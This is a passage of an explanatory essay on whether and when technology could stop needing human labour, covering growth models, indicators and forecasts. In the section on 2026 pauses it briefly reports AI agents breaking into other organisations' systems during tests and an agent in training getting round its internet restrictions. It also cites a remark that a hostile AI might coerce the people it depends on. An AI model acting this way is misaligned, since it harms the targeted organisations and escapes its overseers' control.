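This incentive would come late, though. Just after a wave of automation, there would be plenty of workers for the few tasks left, so hiring them would be cheap. Their pay would make up most of the economy's income only as output approached the ceiling. So companies would have the least reason to automate the last tasks during the period when Binder expects those tasks to be automated. Lee's example of a robot with a human helper shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

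Even so, Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages would eventually lead to full automation, provided that a machine able to do all work is possible at *some* cost. In a simple version of their model, such robots become worth building when

equipment per worker > price of a robot × α ÷ (1 − α)

where α is the share of income that goes to equipment. With α at one third, equipment per worker has to exceed half the price of a robot.

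Building robots to replace workers could take a long time to become worthwhile. Suppose each worker has $200,000 worth of equipment, this grows by 2 per cent a year, and a robot able to replace a worker costs $1 million. Building robots would become worthwhile after about 46 years, or after more than 160 if the robot cost $10 million. Robots would probably get cheaper in the meantime, which would shorten the wait, but the argument alone doesn't show that full automation will happen this century.

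If automation continues at historical rates, people will still do some tasks in 2100. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has automated about 1.7 per cent of its remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the human share of tasks would fall from 19 per cent in 2023 to about 5 per cent in 2100. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 per cent a year, it would fall below 1 per cent. A constant rate never brings the share to zero, because each year's reduction is a fraction of what is left.

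In Jones and Tonetti's full simulations, economic growth speeds up because automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past business automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. For about 75 years, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same as one that never will. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti regard these scenarios as extremes and expect something in between.

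In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because they think automation will come sooner. The weak-link model can't settle that disagreement, because it calculates the effects of a given speed of automation, and its estimates of that speed are based on machines that were much less general than today's AI.

### Tasks that technology doesn't need

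Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people might keep doing for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only the rewiring is clearly work that technology depends on.

If chip plants couldn't run without a few human repairers, those workers' wages would hardly show up in GDP. A model of total output therefore can't be used to tell whether technology is close to no longer needing human labour.

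Some weak links don't involve labour. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land or natural resources. Shortages of these could stop an economy from growing, but they wouldn't create jobs.

### Slow diffusion

Companies may take decades to adopt machines that already work, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They cite electricity as one precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around the motors, which took around forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals and power stations.

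In reply, Binder points out that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. He also thinks AI able to do any job would fit into existing offices as a skilled recruit does, without needing new infrastructure the way a railway needs tracks. He adds that a few years of slow adoption would be a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive.

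Comparing AI to a new recruit works well for office work but less well for a mine, where somebody has to buy the robots, adapt the site and satisfy the safety inspectors. People can also try a chatbot in minutes, but companies take years to reorganise, so fast early adoption is weak evidence that AI will quickly replace workers.

Slow adoption doesn't always keep technology dependent on people. A power station that robots already run well doesn't need a human operator, even if the law requires one. But where nobody has built the robots, the station still needs its staff. When technology stops needing human labour depends on how fast the machines spread, so rules that protect jobs delay that point only if they discourage companies from building the machines.

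### Is full automation inevitable?

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, thinks nobody can prevent full automation. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that physics and economic incentives largely determine what people invent, and in what order. They point out that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1876, lawyers for two inventors of the telephone filed patent papers on the same day. In 1886, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. When the Spanish met the Aztecs, their peoples had been separated for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigation, money, bureaucracies and cities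 with streets in a grid.

People who doubt that countries will hold back AI accept that some restraint has worked. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it could burn coal and gas instead. Countries have held back from cloning people, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They argue that people can give up a technology if it has a good substitute or is slow to bring benefits, but that AI that replaces workers has no good substitute and would bring benefits quickly.

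Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that merely assists them. A person with better cleaning tools can still clean only one room at a time, for example, while a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there.

In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago replies that the history is less orderly. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for almost two thousand years. So societies can go without a useful technology for centuries, even when they have everything they need to make it.

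He also objects that the essay changes its claim halfway through. The claim is at first that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, but later it covers only technologies that give a quick and overwhelming advantage. If any technology people failed to develop is assumed not to have offered such an advantage, no example could prove the theory wrong.

This criticism is fair, but Drago's examples are weaker evidence against the narrower claim, which is the one that matters for AI. While the Aztecs were deciding whether to use carts, no rival that had them was conquering their neighbours. His main example of successful steering is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years until it could compete with fossil fuels. That shows people can deliberately develop a better substitute, which is quite different from giving up the benefits of energy.

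Drago thinks AI that assists people might be a good enough substitute for AI that replaces them. He wants personal AI models that use what their owners know, tools that are superhuman in one narrow field, and cheap models that small businesses can run themselves. He expects these to improve quickly because they would have many customers, but admits he can't guarantee the approach will work. Both sides also have a commercial interest in the debate. Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for engineers, and Drago co-founded a company that builds personal AI.

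The ceiling formula unexpectedly gives his argument some support. A society that chose to keep people in one task in 20 could still become 20 times richer before it lost much output by doing so, so nobody would have to choose between human work and prosperity straight away. But once output got near the ceiling, the society would give up more output with each further year of restraint.

### Competition between countries

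Binder expects any ban to fail because of that cost. If one American state forbade the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring one. If the United States gave them up, China could end up with a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. Because the temptation would never go away, Binder concludes that someone would give in.

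One permissive country would be enough for technology to stop needing human labour. Nuclear weapons are therefore a discouraging precedent. Restraint has limited them to nine countries after eighty years, but it didn't prevent their development.

However, a fully automated economy would be harder to hide than a bomb and much harder to build alone. It would need advanced AI chips, most of which come from TSMC. For now, a handful of governments could therefore keep the necessary equipment from a country that wanted to automate fully. That power would shrink as more countries learned to make chips, and those governments also have the most to gain from automation.

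### Resistance and pauses in 2026

Public resistance has not yet slowed AI much. The world's stock of AI computing power was still growing rapidly despite the data centre projects cancelled in early 2026. National governments can act faster. According to Binder, the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

The AI companies themselves stopped some valuable work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions,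 OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

These pauses show that companies will slow down somewhat when they fear their own systems. But the companies set the terms themselves, and each pause was either short or due to end once the safeguards improved. Competition also limited what they would promise. In February, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

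In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader plan in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps need the cooperation of companies and governments that disagree with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

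Scrutiny increased in the autumn, but there was no clear slowdown. METR found faster progress at Anthropic over a period that included the summer's pause.

### Delays that could last until 2100

Whether a delay could keep human labour necessary for the rest of the century depends largely on when the delay begins. If machines could do all the necessary work by 2050, and then took as long to spread as electric motors took to transform factories, they would finish spreading around 2090. A ten-year pause would move that to around 2100. If the machines were ready by 2035, the same two delays would end around 2085.

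Slow adoption and temporary pauses are likely to keep human labour necessary until 2100 only if machines that can replace it arrive late. A permanent ban could keep it necessary even if they arrived early, but every country able to build an automated economy would have to respect the ban for decades. Nothing that governments or companies agreed to in 2026 comes close to such a ban.

A physical task that is hard to automate seems a more likely reason for human labour to stay necessary. The task would have to be essential but small, such as a rare repair in a chip plant, so that paying a few specialists cost less than inventing a machine to replace them. Competition between countries wouldn't do much to get it automated, because every country could afford to keep its specialists. Automating it would become urgent only if the economy outgrew the supply of people who could do it.

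## How one could tell that it is happening

Technology could stop needing human labour without any dramatic sign, because the last people it depended on might be a tiny part of the workforce. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) illustrates this with aircraft. When an aircraft flies with one pilot instead of two, output per pilot doubles, much as it did after earlier inventions. When it flies with none, output per pilot becomes infinite. But a drone with no pilot aboard may still have an operator on the ground, so the figure depends on who is counted as a pilot.

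Observers have to rely on indirect indicators because nobody will run the surest test, which would be to send all workers home, including those at power stations, and see what kept working.

### Progress without more researchers

The simplest indicator for development is how fast technology improves while the number of researchers stays the same. An AI company that stopped hiring but kept up its pace for years would have escaped the long trend towards needing more researchers for each advance. No leading company is known to have tried this. Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, but its workforce has been growing too.

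Headcount can be a misleading sign of how much a company still needs human researchers. A company with a constant headcount may be buying more chips, and even ten remaining researchers could be indispensable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes headcount among 14 proposed ways to track automation in AI research, but warns that people can become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around theirs. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it stopped needing people.

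Comparing teams would be more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams on a wide range of tasks, people would add nothing, as in chess. If the mixed teams did better, research would still benefit from people but might not need them. The choice of tasks matters a lot, since AI will look better on well-defined work than on long, vague projects. The rejected results in the small study by Kirgis and colleagues count against AI alone for now.

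### Where the research money goes

The next indicator is how research spending divides between people and computing. Chan and colleagues define

computing share = computing costs for research ÷ all research spending × 100

If a company spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on computing, computing's share of the total is 70 per cent. That share should rise as AI takes over researchers' work. But it also rises if the company trains a bigger model or if chips become more expensive, and neither makes people less necessary.

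Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish a finer breakdown, with separate figures for staff, experiments and running the AI that does research. The last figure would be the most useful, but they found no data on it. OpenAI's report that coding's share of its research computing grew 100-fold in six months doesn't provide this figure. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could now be anything from a fraction of 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

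### What each new model adds

A third indicator for development is how much extra research effort a company gets from each step in AI capability. On the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds about 15 per cent to research effort, and so far each point has added about 9 per cent.

Both numbers are uncertain, but a company could measure the second one directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic could have given the newer model to a randomly chosen half of its teams and compared how much research each half got done. A difference of 15 per cent would be hard to detect, because projects also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Even a rough experiment would be better than asking people how productive they feel.

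Spending data would provide a check. In a simple model that Cunningham and colleagues describe,

extra research effort per point = value of a point in extra AI researchers × share of research spending that goes to running AI

Older estimates imply that raising AI's capability by one point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If a company spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to its research effort. To reach 15 per cent, it would have to spend at least half the budget that way. This suggests the 9 per cent figure is too high, unless companies already spend 30 per cent or more of their research budgets on running AI. However, the formula assumes companies divide their money efficiently, and the estimate of what a point is worth combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

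Even a precise measurement would show only whether research was speeding itself up, not whether it still needed people.

Cunningham and colleagues' wish list also includes the share of technical advances that AI made, the number of researchers and engineers at each level of seniority, and the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would help show how quickly algorithms are improving. Companies may not want competitors to see such figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Outsiders would still have to check the figures, because a company that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated.

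### Code, benchmark scores and layoffs

The share of a company's code that AI writes is easy to report but is weak evidence by itself. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50 per cent for new code at Google, while Anthropic's share has passed 90 per cent. Writing code is only part of the work, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's research is nearly twice as automated as Google's. The share also can't rise above 100 per cent, even if AI keeps taking over more of the research.

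Benchmark scores are more useful as an early warning, since AI has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. But most benchmarks for AI research consist of well-defined software tasks, and the answers sometimes leak into the models' training data. Models also quickly reach the top of a benchmark, after which it can no longer measure improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had already done this on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

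Layoffs are ambiguous evidence that technology is replacing workers, because companies also dismiss people when they lose funding or change plans. A company can also employ few people because it buys so much from others. Slashdot's *The Big Money in Today's Economy Is Going To Capital, Not Labor*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, notes that Nvidia is nearly 20 times as valuable as IBM was in 1985, after inflation, with roughly a tenth as many employees. But Nvidia's headcount excludes the people at TSMC and elsewhere who make its chips.

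### The people AI depends on

For production and maintenance, the most direct indicator is the number of people needed to keep AI systems running, which Cotra guesses is now in the tens of millions. Counting them properly would mean going through the supply chain step by step and recording what people and machines each do at TSMC, in power stations and elsewhere. A steady fall in the number would show that this work was becoming more autonomous. If robots improved but the number hardly changed, they would be helping workers without replacing them.

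The number of people AI depends on varies with how long the AI has to keep running, since it could do without miners and chip makers for a while. It also varies with how much AI there is. Suppose 20 million people support today's AI, and the amount of AI then doubles while the number of people rises to 30 million. The total would have risen by half, but the number needed for a given amount of AI would have fallen by a quarter.

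The number of people AI needs could also fall quickly and then stop falling. If AI still needed 500 people because only they could repair a certain machine in a chip plant, it would still depend on human labour. The size of the group would matter for safety, though, because, as Cotra points out, a hostile system that needs only hundreds or thousands of people might manage by coercing or recruiting them.

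### Robots and the people who repair them

How quickly the number of robots doubles shows whether they are spreading fast enough to replace workers on a large scale. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years, while the much smaller stock of humanoid robots is probably doubling in less than a year.

Such fast growth is easy from a small base, and it is weak evidence of autonomy while people build the robots and many of the robots are used for entertainment. Cotra would want to see graphs of how many humanoids are being made and how good their hands are. A graph of the human hours that go into each new robot would show whether robots were starting to build more robots without people.

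The hours people spend on repairs for each hour a robot works would show how well robots can be left alone. There seems to be no published figure for humanoids. A maker could also reduce the number without saving any labour, by throwing broken robots away instead of repairing them. A better measure would be

human hours per robot-hour = (hours to build + hours to repair + hours to supervise) ÷ hours worked

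where building includes making the parts. Here is an invented example:

| | Maker repairs its robots | Maker throws them away |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a robot works in its lifetime | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Human hours to build it | 200 | 200 |
| Human hours to repair it | 100 | 0 |
| Human hours to supervise it | 50 | 20 |
| Human hours per robot-hour | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The second maker needs no repairers but uses more human labour overall. Supervision should include anyone who steers a robot remotely when it can't proceed on its own, since a video of the robot wouldn't show them.

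### Nordhaus's tests

If machines took over most work, the economy should eventually look different. Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year and devised six tests of whether the United States was approaching one. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates some of these tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
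|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace workers | Ambiguous | Left out as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out, since it could go either way |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
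| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out for now as hard to measure |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, including some it added itself. It rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence" overall.

If nothing had changed, each indicator would have a one in five chance of a mild or strong rating, so two or three would get one by luck. Six did, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because several of the indicators overlap and the method deliberately treats the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Capital's share of income, for example, gets its strong rating because it has kept rising, as it was already doing before modern AI.

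Nordhaus also projected the trends forward. In his model, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80 per cent. That share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. In the latest American data, labour's share is 53 per cent, which leaves 47 per cent for capital. At the same rate, the remaining 33 points would take another 70 years, so the projected date has barely changed. Nordhaus calls this kind of projection primitive, and it would miss a sudden acceleration.

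Growth figures can also fail to show such a change. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that official statistics understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they left out most of the income Nvidia generated in the country. It thought the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

The Stanford indicator closest to the question of human labour measures how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a device for $100, pays $10 to its workers and $50 for parts, and keeps $40 for its owners. The parts makers split their $50 equally between workers and owners. The factory looks 80 per cent automated, because its owners receive $40 of the $50 it adds, but the figure for the whole device is 65 per cent, because owners receive $65 of the $100 price. That figure would reach 100 per cent if machines could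 make the device, and everything needed to make it, without any paid labour.

For electronics, this share is flat or falling slightly, and even the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. That is fairly good evidence that American production isn't becoming much more autonomous yet. But the share would also rise if a chip maker raised its prices without replacing anyone, and it could be high even if production still depended on a few repairers.

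### Wages, investment and electricity

A falling labour share is consistent with growing autonomy, but its level depends on the definition. For the third quarter of 2025, the official figure for American businesses outside farming was 53.8 per cent. The Wall Street Journal's analysis put the share of all domestic income at 51.4 per cent for the same quarter, down from 58 per cent in 1980. Haver Analytics, a data company, leaves out taxes on production and imports and finds a fall from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022.

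The choice of how to measure labour's share of income can change the conclusion. In June, *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) reported a record low and partly linked it to AI. Haver Analytics, with data up to the first quarter of 2026, said AI had not yet caused a further fall. Taxes may explain part of the difference. Money from a new tariff goes to the government, so it can lower the official labour share even if no machine has replaced a worker.

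Investment should also rise if robots can staff new factories. So far, information-processing equipment has only regained the share of all business equipment that it had in the early 2000s. It reached that share during the dot-com boom, when technology had no prospect of replacing most workers, so an investment boom alone doesn't show that people are becoming less necessary.

Electricity generation is harder to fake with accounting. Binder calculates that as a fully automated economy took off, generation would first double in about four years, or grow roughly 19 per cent a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees only a slight increase above the historical average. Faster growth could also come from electric cars or data centres that people still build and maintain.

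### Long-term interest rates

Interest rates could give an earlier signal, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer more. In the standard formula,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of income

where "real" means after inflation and θ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. If impatience is 1 per cent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 20 per cent gives 21. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish formalised this argument for AI in 2025. Machines that earned more for their owners would push rates up as well.

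The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds as an indicator. It finds that yields are somewhat high but not clearly outside their historical range, and considers this mild evidence. Investors evidently don't expect economic growth of 20 per cent any time soon, though they could be wrong.

High interest rates would be an ambiguous sign. Heavy government borrowing can raise them, and so could a widespread belief that AI will kill everyone, because people who expect to die soon save less. Low rates wouldn't rule out a later transition, since a ten-year bond bought in 2026 matures in 2036 and its yield may barely react to a boom expected in the 2060s.

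### The latest readings

Only some of these indicators could directly confirm that human labour is no longer needed, and the most direct ones are the least well measured. That point could also arrive with little warning. Chan and colleagues note that automating the last human task in AI research might speed up progress dramatically but barely change most of their measures.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that would signal completion |
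|---|---|---|
| Progress with the number of researchers held constant | Untested; Anthropic's pace has doubled, but with a growing staff | Progress continues with no researchers, in AI and every other field |
| Split of research spending | Staff about a third in an older estimate; spending on running AI unpublished | Companies could spend nothing on staff and still make progress |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | Very roughly 9 per cent | None, since it measures acceleration |
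| People whose absence would stop AI | Tens of millions, on Cotra's guess | Zero, and the same for all other technology |
| Doubling time of the robot stock | Six years for industrial robots, probably under one for humanoids | Any speed, if no people are needed to make the robots |
| Human hours per robot-hour | No published figure for humanoids | Zero, including the making of robots and parts |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Flat or slightly falling | 100 per cent, and the same in every industry |
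| US labour share | 53.0 per cent | None alone; close to zero would be a strong hint |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to the level of the early 2000s | None alone |
| Growth in US electricity generation | Slightly above average | None alone; about 19 per cent a year would fit a rapid transition |
| Ten-year real interest rate | High, but within its historical range | None; around 20 per cent would suggest that investors expect explosive growth |

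## Forecasts for this century

Forecasts that sound alike often predict different things. If "artificial general intelligence by 2030" means only that AI could do most work done at a computer, mining and maintaining power lines could still take about as many people as before. Such a forecast helps in judging how soon some research might run without people, but it doesn't predict when technology will stop needing human labour.

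### Dates for work at a computer

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports how experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks to a barely acceptable standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time.

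Even within office work, that would leave people many failures to catch. If a job consisted of ten such tasks and failures were independent, AI would complete all ten between 28 and 74 per cent of the time. The study includes only tasks that a language model can attempt, so its forecast doesn't cover physical work.

Clark thinks there is a more than 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI could build its own successor with no human involvement. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two, but thinks the leading models may be harder because they cost so much and take so many people to build. An AI that built its successor would automate one kind of development, but the new model would still run on chips that people make and maintain.

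Tao Lin, who works on AI safeguards at Anthropic, has given an even earlier date. According to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*, he thinks AI could match or beat the best human experts in almost every field within 15 months. He also thinks nearly everyone will eventually become unemployable, but he expects that to happen considerably later, partly because companies haven't yet built enough robots.

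### Dates for self-sufficient AI

Only a few people have given dates for anything close to completion. In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee gave dates for self-sufficient AI, which could keep going if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, or by about 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, or about 2076, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never arrive.

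In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy, where AI can barely keep the research going alone, within a couple of years. She expects parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy, where people only get in the way, at most a year later. Supremacy would then come in about 2031, leaving only about five years before her date for AI to learn the physical jobs and for companies to build enough robots.

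Lee thinks just building the robots would take longer than that. Once a prototype has all the relevant abilities of a human body, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. He is less sceptical about AI itself. Cotra recalls him writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. So most of the forty-year gap between their dates comes from their disagreement about robots' bodies and how fast they can spread.

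Even Lee's median falls 24 years before the end of the century. But these are two people's judgements, not a consensus, and the milestone they forecast is narrower than completion.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI research venues.

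The surveys cover two similar-sounding milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, researchers are told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

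Reports of the results sometimes omit the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. If that were so, slow adoption could explain why researchers expect full automation so much later, but the question excludes adoption.

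The table shows the date by which researchers, taken together, gave each milestone a 50 per cent chance of being reached. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Year of survey | Machines better at every task | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
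| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In the latest round, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines able to do every job would be possible by 2098. This was the first time their 50 per cent date for full automation of labour had fallen before 2100. They were very unsure about the timing. In 2023 they gave full automation a 10 per cent chance by 2037, almost eighty years before the date they gave that year for a 50 per cent chance.

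The gap between the two columns is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, researchers have to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

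Thinking about a surgeon, or about the hardest job imaginable, plausibly makes people more cautious than thinking about "every task". If so, the later dates could be the more considered ones. But researchers in the same survey gave a median chance of 60 per cent that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. That suggests a wait of less than 30 years, not 69, although the question didn't mention cost.

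The sample has weaknesses too. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses, about 10 per cent of the recipients answered, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. A low response rate doesn't necessarily bias the results, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

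The age of the answers may matter more, because researchers gave them in December 2024, when Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results for April and May 2026. The median panelist saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

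The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, so the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050.

The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation covered. But the definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations, which excludes electricians, miners and the technicians who repair machines in chip plants. The panel is more cautious than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Its date for non-physical work alone is eight years later than their date for all tasks, including physical ones.

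The institute also asked economists about jobs in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. They expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, and NDTV reports that they attributed only about half of that fall to AI. They evidently think most people could still have jobs even if machines were better at much of the work. The forecast doesn't show how many of those jobs technology would depend on.

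Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as a general AI system, an AI must pass a long conversation test with human judges, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car with robotic arms. The model car requires some manual skill, but the definition leaves out the robot's cost and how long it lasts, as well as heavy work, outdoor work and the making of more robots.

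### Extrapolating 12,000 years of growth

Other forecasters start from the history of the whole economy. Roodman used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on roughly $400 a year each, to 2019. Output rose over that period from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion (all figures are in 1990 dollars). His model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, and adds random shocks to represent events like the Black Death.

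When fitted to the data, Roodman's model implies that each doubling of output tends to take less time than the last. If the next doubling took 20 years, the one after it 10, then 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within 40 years, and output would become infinite at a definite date. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. In the model, output is almost certain to become infinite by 2100.

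Roodman acknowledges that infinite output is impossible. This doesn't entirely refute the model, since growth could speed up for a long time before reaching a limit the model leaves out. Its poor fit to recent history is a bigger problem. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, the actual size of the economy in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, so it underestimated the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990 it has overestimated growth, which has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

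That slowdown has continued. The simplest version of Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019, compared with the normal rate of around 3 per cent. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and that this one might too. That is possible, but it is no reason to expect the burst by 2047.

The model also does not represent workers separately. Richer countries now have fewer children, so if growth did explode, machines would presumably have to supply the labour. That inference comes from outside the model, which would give the same date whether people or machines did the work.

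### Davidson's report on explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100. At that rate, it would double in less than three years.

Past economic growth supports two conflicting forecasts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, which suggests that it will continue to grow at about that rate. But the annual growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent, which suggests that it could next rise to 30 per cent.

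Davidson reconciles the two with the loop between output, people and ideas that Roodman also describes. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could replace people in both making goods and doing research, the loop could start again, with output paying for more AI systems instead of more children. Many economic models of ordinary modern growth also produce explosive growth once machines can easily replace workers. Davidson's third argument, which doesn't depend on a model, is that growth has sped up before for reasons people still dispute, so it would be odd to rule out its speeding up again.

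The world economy has never grown by 30 per cent a year, which is one objection to forecasts of such growth. However, 3 per cent would have looked equally strange when the normal rate was 0.3 per cent. This shows that growth can reach an unprecedented rate, but it doesn't make a new acceleration likely.

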